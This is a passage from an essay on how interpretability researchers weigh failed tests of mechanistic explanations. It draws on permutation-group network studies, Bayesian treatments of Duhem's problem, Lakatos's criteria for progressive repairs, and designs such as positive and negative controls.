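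A false explanation can make the guarantee weaker but never wrong, because the third step compares the idealised network with the real one. There is also a way to get a perfect guarantee without any explanation, which is to run the network on all 14,400 pairs. A good explanation should therefore save work. If the new one is right, the margin is the same for every pair, so a single run of the idealised network is enough to find it. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. (These times leave out the work of finding the pattern in each network.)

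Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five elements and tried both the coset explanation and their own.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% |
| Coset explanation | 0% |
| ρ-set explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-set explanation, the 55 networks it fits | 91.7% |

The coset explanation gave 0% for every network. The ρ-set explanation gave nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the rest. The 55 networks account for essentially all of the 50.4%, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%.

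The other 45 networks depart from the explanation because the five numbers vary between neurons, some of the pairs are missing, or both. Networks in which the numbers vary also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, as though training had got stuck on a poorer solution. The researchers found these departures by examining networks with poor guarantees, so the 91.7% measures how well the explanation works where its conditions hold. For a network that nobody has inspected, 50.4% is the better guide.

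### Why 0% is weak evidence against cosets

Wu and colleagues don't conclude from the score of 0% on 100 networks that the coset explanation is false, because their proof needed more than the explanation provides. The explanation specifies that a neuron's values are constant on cosets and cancel for one of them, but not how large the other values are or exactly what the third list looks like. Wherever the explanation left something open, the proof had to allow for the worst case. The idealised networks gave the right answer a positive margin, but the limit on how much they could differ from the real networks was far larger than that margin.

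Another problem was the bias, which Stander and colleagues' explanation does not mention. Wu and colleagues found that it was large in practice and would have weakened the guarantee for every pair. They trained networks without a bias for this test and still got 0%, perhaps because the third lists in those networks included the same amount.

A different proof based on cosets might have done better. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that translating an informal explanation into a rigorous guarantee "is itself informal, by necessity". The 0% result shows that this particular proof guarantees nothing about these networks. It would show that the network does not use cosets only if every true explanation led to a useful guarantee.

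The researchers' own ρ-set explanation is a counterexample to that assumption. They also tried two ways of using it to prove an upper limit on the loss, and neither gave a meaningful result. If a failed proof were enough to refute an explanation, these failures would count against the ρ-set explanation even in networks where it guarantees nearly 100% accuracy.

### What is left of the two explanations

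The dispute showed that neither of the first two explanations was complete. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had both the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found in single neurons and the pattern that Stander and colleagues found. But how the neurons combine to produce the answer remains unclear in nearly half of these networks, so the two patterns together are not enough to explain it.

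The narrower claim that the network uses cosets and not representations is also false, at least for the networks that fit the new explanation. Stander and colleagues had argued that the evidence of representations was a by-product of cosets. But real neurons contain only one representation, and cosets alone don't explain this. Adding 1 to each of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 would leave them constant on cosets but mix in a second representation. Conversely, the trace in the standard representation belongs to one representation but is not constant on cosets.

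The new explanation keeps both observations. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of numbers belongs to a single representation and is constant on cosets exactly when it comes from a ρ-set as described above. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) credit them with unifying the two accounts. Lan and colleagues call both earlier papers partially correct, but say the papers' methods made them impossible to compare. That seems too strong, given that Stander and colleagues had used the same network and training setup as the other paper. The two groups had described different properties of the same neurons, and each took the property it described to be the whole mechanism.

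Later work explains part of why training produces these patterns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a similar network each neuron almost always settles on a single representation, and that its weights take a simple form built from two vectors, which matches what Wu and colleagues saw. The proof assumes neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU, trained on every pair with an approximate loss. Marchetti and colleagues call this simple form essentially equivalent to ρ-sets. This slightly overstates the equivalence, because Wu and colleagues also require one of the two vectors to stay fixed under some of the permutations, and without this condition the values need not be constant on cosets.

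The networks that don't fit are still a problem. They made up 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five elements, 48% of those trained on permutations of four, and 78% of those trained on the group of 60 even permutations of five. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum from some of its terms, much as an integral can be estimated from a few points, but they have not shown this.

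## Dividing the blame after a failure

The coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues gave reasons why their own proof might be at fault, but did not estimate how likely that was. Bayesian philosophers of science think a rough estimate is often possible. A researcher assigns a probability to the hypothesis and to each auxiliary assumption, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how far a failed prediction should lower each probability.

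### Newton's theory and the Moon

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, simplifies a calculation that first appeared in 1979. Observations showed that the Moon's motion was very slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace announced that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers took it as a triumph. Adams, who had also worked out where to look for Neptune, later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the theory no longer fitted. Astronomers were not much troubled. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that changes in the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. (If tides slow the Earth's rotation, the day gets longer and the Moon seems to speed up.)

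Dorling gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent.

| Newton's theory | Assumption | Prior | Relative chance of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. Newton's theory now has a probability of 0.36/0.4012, or 0.897, so it has hardly changed. The probability of the assumption has dropped from 0.6 to 0.0012/0.4012, or 0.003.

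The result depends mostly on the 0.02, Dorling's estimate of the share of rivals to Newton's theory that could have accounted for such an effect with the Earth's rotation steady. Because the rivals had the same difficulty as Newton's theory, the observation gave astronomers little reason to prefer them. The starting probabilities matter less. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07, so nearly all the blame still falls on the assumption.

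When plausible rival theories easily predict the awkward result, the result counts against the theory instead. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, when most other theories predicted a rise. Claims about attention heads are usually in the same position. For example, if a head does something other than copy names, we would expect it to fail a copying test.

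Michael Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, offers a formula that doesn't mention rivals. If an experiment shows that a hypothesis $H$ and an auxiliary $A$ are not both true, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H) \times \frac{1 - P(A \mid H)}{1 - P(H \land A)}$$

For the Moon, this gives Newton's theory a probability of $0.9 \times 0.4 / 0.46$, or 0.78, and the assumption 0.13. Both figures are far from Dorling's because the formula treats the observation as equally likely in the last three rows of the table. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's idealisation is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. Strevens replied that they had misread the central claim. The formula is meant to isolate the effect of refuting the combination of $H$ and $A$, and the evidence may also bear on $H$ in other ways. This defence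 is fair, but to find the full effect of a failure, a researcher still has to estimate how likely the failure was under each alternative.

### A sentence with three versions

The same method works when a sentence has several formal versions. In this invented example, at most one of three versions can be true, and the sentence is true if any of them is. The first version has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.2 each, which leaves a probability of 0.2 that all three are false.

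Each version has its own test, and the auxiliary assumptions behind each test hold with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If the version is true and its auxiliaries hold, the test still fails 5% of the time by chance. In every other case it fails 80% of the time. A true version therefore fails its test with a probability of

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.125$$

and a false one with a probability of 0.8.

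Suppose the first version fails its test. Multiplying each prior by the chance of this failure gives

$$0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.05 \quad \text{for the first version}, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16 \quad \text{for each of the other three possibilities}$$

These add up to 0.53, so the first version's probability is now 0.05/0.53, or 0.09, and the sentence's is now $(0.05 + 0.16 + 0.16)/0.53$, or 0.70.

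If the second version then fails its own test, we multiply its 0.16 by 0.125 and the other three numbers by 0.8, which gives 0.040, 0.020, 0.128 and 0.128. If the third version also fails, they become 0.032, 0.016, 0.016 and 0.102. Dividing each set of numbers by its total gives the probabilities below, which don't always add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| | At the start | First version fails | Second fails too | Third fails too |
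|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Second version | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Third version | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| None of them | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| The sentence | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The first failure nearly rules out the version tested but hardly lowers the probability of the sentence, because the other two versions become more likely. More tests of the first version would not change this, since even if that version were certainly false, the sentence would still have a probability of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

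The first version's probability also recovers from 0.09 to 0.19 as its rivals fail, because it becomes more plausible that the first test was faulty. If the first version is true, there is a 64% chance that its auxiliaries were false (0.08 of the 0.125), and otherwise the test failed by chance.

In this example, unlike Dorling's, most of the blame falls on the hypothesis. The first failure lowers the probability of that test's auxiliaries only from 0.90 to 0.85, because a false version usually fails whether or not the auxiliaries hold.

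### Where the probabilities could come from

A researcher could base a prior on how similar claims have fared, but the prior would depend on which claims count as similar. Only about 0.3% of OpenAI's neuron descriptions scored at least 0.8, which suggests a very low prior for a claim about a neuron. A claim that a research team has chosen to investigate for months presumably has a better chance, though nobody has measured how much better.

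Experts' predictions before a result are another possible source, but experts disagree. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports a discussion about the nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT. Chris Olah predicted that the probes were doing calculations on an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, thought the representation itself was nonlinear. Both knew the evidence well, and averaging their opinions would have hidden the disagreement.

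Such disputes affect the final probability but need not affect the factor by which the evidence changes the odds. In the example, the three failures together multiply the odds of the sentence by 0.125/0.8, or about 0.16. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to 0.625 to 1, a probability of 0.38, as in the table. Someone who gives the versions the same relative weights but gives the sentence a prior of 0.50 ends at 0.14, and someone who starts at 0.95 ends at 0.75. A paper can therefore report the factor of 0.16 and let readers apply it to their own priors.

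The factor depends on how reliable the auxiliaries are, which may be just as disputed. After three failures, the sentence has a probability of 0.64 if the auxiliaries hold with a probability of only 0.6, and 0.20 if the researcher has made sure that they hold.

The example also assumes that at most one version can be true and that the list of versions is complete. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue against assuming that a network has one true decomposition, since biologists study the same organism as cells, organs and whole systems without having to choose. Two versions at different levels could both be true, much as the networks that multiply permutations fit both a pattern of cosets and a pattern of representations. As for completeness, "none of them" includes any true version that nobody listed, such as "mine" and "yours"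 before anyone thought of those labels. If any reasonable version would make the sentence true, part of the 0.62 may count towards the sentence being true.

Some philosophers reject the Bayesian approach altogether. Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that it does not help decide which hypothesis to blame, and that scientists often solve this problem by testing the auxiliaries separately. Even Hartmann (2024), a Bayesian, doubts that Dorling's reconstruction of the Moon case would have impressed Lakatos, and sees more value in Bayesian methods as an aid to scientific reasoning. The invented example supports Mayo on the practical point. Three failures lower the sentence's probability from 0.80 to 0.20 if someone has checked the auxiliaries, but only to 0.38 otherwise. The calculation is still useful for showing how much difference such a check makes.

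### Repairs that predict something new

After a failure, researchers often repair the hypothesis instead of calculating its probability. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, gives a test for such repairs. It covers changes to auxiliary assumptions and what he calls "semantical reinterpretations", which in interpretability means choosing another formal version of the same sentence.

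A repair is theoretically progressive if it predicts a new fact, one that was improbable or even impossible according to the old theory. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. A repair that does not meet both conditions is degenerating. A prediction of more of the same, such as that the next swan will be white after seeing one white swan, does not count as new.

Relabelling the Othello board passes the test. Nanda and colleagues found that adding one fixed direction to the network's activations turns a disc over, which there would be little reason to expect if the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear way. The new labels also imply that a linear probe trained on one player's turns should work on the other's with its output reversed. Nanda reports near-perfect accuracy on the turns used for training and reasonably good transfer to the other player's.

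The relabelling also led Nanda and colleagues to an unexpected discovery. Linear probes could identify which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of up to 0.97. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs made the network play mostly as if the disc had not been flipped, with 0.49 errors instead of 1.69. One expectation failed, because late in the game the network often finds the legal moves before it has the complete board. Lakatos requires only some of the new predictions to succeed, so this failure does not make the repair degenerating, but it limits what the board explains.

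One repair to the induction-head hypothesis, the fourth version, fails the test because it predicted nothing new. It raised the score by exempting four heads from the swaps, so it ruled out less than the third version. The fifth replaced the exemption with a specific claim that could have failed and turned out to be nearly right. Lakatos applies the terms "progressive" and "degenerating" to a series of theories, and this series improved again with the fifth version. The evidence still came from the same network and the same kind of text, so looking for the same behaviour in another network would be a stronger test.

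Mechanistic Validity applies the idea more strictly than Lakatos does, calling a circuit degenerating if researchers found it by patching and have only evaluated it by patching. But a patching experiment on a new kind of prompt can reveal an unexpected fact, and a different method can just confirm a known one.

One weakness of Lakatos's test is that the evidence may take a long time to arrive. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that astronomers did not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus. Until then, saying that the effect was too small to see might have looked like an excuse. A second weakness is that a repair can pass the test while the claim it protects is false. Mayo (1996) reports in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Lakatos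 conceded that one can defend the central claims of any theory in a progressive way.

### Designs that clear a suspect

Researchers can design a study to rule out some explanations of a failure before it happens, which is better than dividing the blame afterwards. Each design below rules out a different explanation.

| Design | What it can clear | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List the admissible versions beforehand | A change of meaning after the result | A version that nobody thought of |
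| Fix the metric, threshold and dataset | A choice made to get the result | A poor choice made in advance |
| Test networks with a known mechanism | The code, the intervention and the search for a map | Differences between those networks and ordinary ones |
| Test random networks | The pass mark, if someone calls a low score a near miss | Why the trained network did no better |
| Vary one auxiliary at a time | That auxiliary | Auxiliaries that stayed the same |
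| Test predictions on which versions disagree | Every version whose prediction comes true | The auxiliaries behind the prediction |

Listing the versions of a claim and fixing the metric in advance prevents critics, as well as defenders, from picking whichever version or metric gives the result they want. In the invented patching example, the name-copying head passed when scored by logit difference and failed when scored by probability, so a critic could have chosen probability to refute the claim. Mechanistic Validity warns of "metric switching", in which a researcher sets a threshold for one score and then reports another. Its example of a proper condition is that the claim fails if interchange intervention accuracy falls below 0.10 on reworded prompts, measured with the same procedure that found the circuit. Under this framework, a claim without such a condition can never be more than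 "Proposed", however good the later evidence looks.

Testing a network with a known mechanism is a positive control. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes such networks by compiling short programs into transformers. If a test fails on a compiled network where the claim is true, something is wrong with the test. But compiled weights look unlike trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, partly solves this by training networks to carry out known programs internally, which gives them more realistic weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* adds that a network trained on the same task may not use the mechanism that the compiled program's author wrote.

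Positive controls also let a researcher measure how often a true version fails its test. In the three-version example, that probability was assumed to be 0.125. Suppose a researcher runs the test on networks where the first version is known to be true, and the version fails on 70% of them. A failure on the network of interest would then lower the probability of the first version only from 0.40 to 0.37, because true versions fail almost as often as false ones.

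A random network is a negative control, because training has not put any mechanism into it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had not corrected for the many statistical comparisons they ran. The paper shows that a simple probe could partly predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, a language model, with random parameters. Random networks are most useful for checking successes, but they also help with failures. If a trained network scores 0.69 against a pass mark of 0.80, the claim's defenders may say that it nearly passed. If random networks also score 0.69, lowering the pass mark enough for the trained network to pass would not support the claim, because the random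 networks would pass too.

The paper suggests other comparisons that take little work to build, such as randomising only one part of the network or using a copy from early in training. These are informative when a fully random network is too easy to beat. For example, a probe that beats the fully random network but not an otherwise random network with trained embeddings may be reading information already in the embeddings.

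Varying one auxiliary at a time shows whether the failure depends on it. Repeating a test unchanged is much less useful, since a faulty auxiliary will probably cause the same failure again. If the first version in the example fails a second time, its probability falls from 0.09 to 0.06 with the same auxiliaries, and to 0.02 with new and independent ones.

Some choices matter only in combination, so changing one at a time can miss their effect. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) fixed in advance a full grid of 18,480 analyses of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, combining different ways to search for a circuit, ablate components, choose prompts and score the result. Changing one choice at a time from any one of these analyses would have taken only 37 more. The paper's flip rate, a measure of how often the conclusion changes with the analysis, was between 0.70 and 0.77 however the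 circuits were grouped by size, and 0.57 when size was ignored. Under one rule for setting the threshold, 52% of the 15,840 combinations to which it applied produced no circuit. A single failure to find a circuit on this task is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, even if the researchers fixed every choice beforehand.

The last design can do the most to separate versions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area are active. Each half might maintain this activity by itself, each might serve as a backup for the other, or neither might be able to maintain it alone. Researchers briefly silenced one half, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover in time for the movement.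 Together, these results suggest that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown whether the recovery came from that half or from the other.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a translation example that shows why the inputs must also separate the versions. Suppose every doctor in a dataset is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the network choose the masculine "el doctor" might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Distinguishing these two versions requires sentences outside the dataset, such as ones about female doctors or male nurses, for which the versions predict different activations.

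### Proposals from 2026

Several recent papers propose that researchers do more of this routinely. Lin and Liu ask researchers who make a claim about a network's mechanism to say whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that connects the evidence to it, list the assumptions, stress-test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. The last two are especially useful after a failure. If the result held under a different ablation method, readers can rule out the choice of method as the cause. They can also see which conclusions still stand if they know which assumptions each one depends on.

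Disclosure alone doesn't make a test good, and a strict threshold doesn't either, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* shows with its own results. The paper sets four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a small transformer that reads brackets. One requires a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing single components. The first predictions came from attribution patching, which estimates an effect from the slope of the output at the current activations. Over five training runs, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

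The paper blames the estimate, an auxiliary part of the test, and is probably right to, because slopes are small and noisy near the end of training. It switches to integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes along the whole path from the average activation to the actual one, and the correlations then exceed 0.999. But the sum of those slopes mathematically equals the measured effect, so the test can no longer fail. The paper acknowledges this and adds that only one of the four bars is a real test of the explanation on the network it came from. That bar requires the explanation's output probabilities to match the network's, and the explanation narrowly missed it, with a discrepancy 1.74 times the limit.

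Hu and colleagues divide the search for a mechanism into five questions: which parts of the network to study, whether the network uses the information found there, what each part does with it, how the parts work together, and what stays the same in other networks or conditions. How the researcher measures things affects every answer. This order helps to limit what a failure refutes. If a head fails a test of whether it copies names, the evidence that it matters for the task can still hold, because that evidence answers an earlier question. The failure may also be a reason to return to the first question and consider a group of heads instead of one.

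### The case for exploring first

Requirements like these could stifle exploratory work. The best example is the relabelling of Othello discs as "mine" and "yours", which Nanda found while looking through the network, not on a list of admissible versions. Nanda noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, and on the next player's turn it responded to the same two squares with the colours reversed. The main results took about 20 hours of work. If the original researchers had first drawn up a list of versions that looked complete, it would probably have contained black, white and empty squares, and the failure of the linear probes would have seemed more conclusive than it was.

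Lakatos made a similar argument about mathematics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Euler conjectured that the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. For a cube this is $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 4. This could mean that the conjecture is false, or that nobody had said clearly enough what counts as a solid. On Lakatos's view, mathematicians sharpened the concept by arguing about such cases, and could not have defined it properly at the start. "Represents the board" may need the same treatment, because a definition fixed too early can settle the question in favour of whatever its author thought of first.

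Joshi and colleagues write that their checklist is not meant to discourage exploration or make it harder to publish. They want a paper to state what kind of evidence it has, which alternatives it cannot tell apart and how far its results extend. Papers may not do this well. When several language models rated 186 claims from the literature, four of them each judged between 34% and 51% of the claims to be stronger than the method allowed, although the models agreed with each other only moderately.

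The objection counts much more against requiring a fixed list of versions before researchers explore a network than before they run a test meant to settle something. Researchers can publish an exploratory result as a suggestion and add the versions it produces to the list for the next test. That test needs new data because, as Asiaee points out, researchers who keep refining a hypothesis on the same data can be misled by the final score. New data is usually easy to get in interpretability, since a researcher can write new prompts in an afternoon. But the new prompts still run on the same network, so a pattern peculiar to that network will show up in the new data too.
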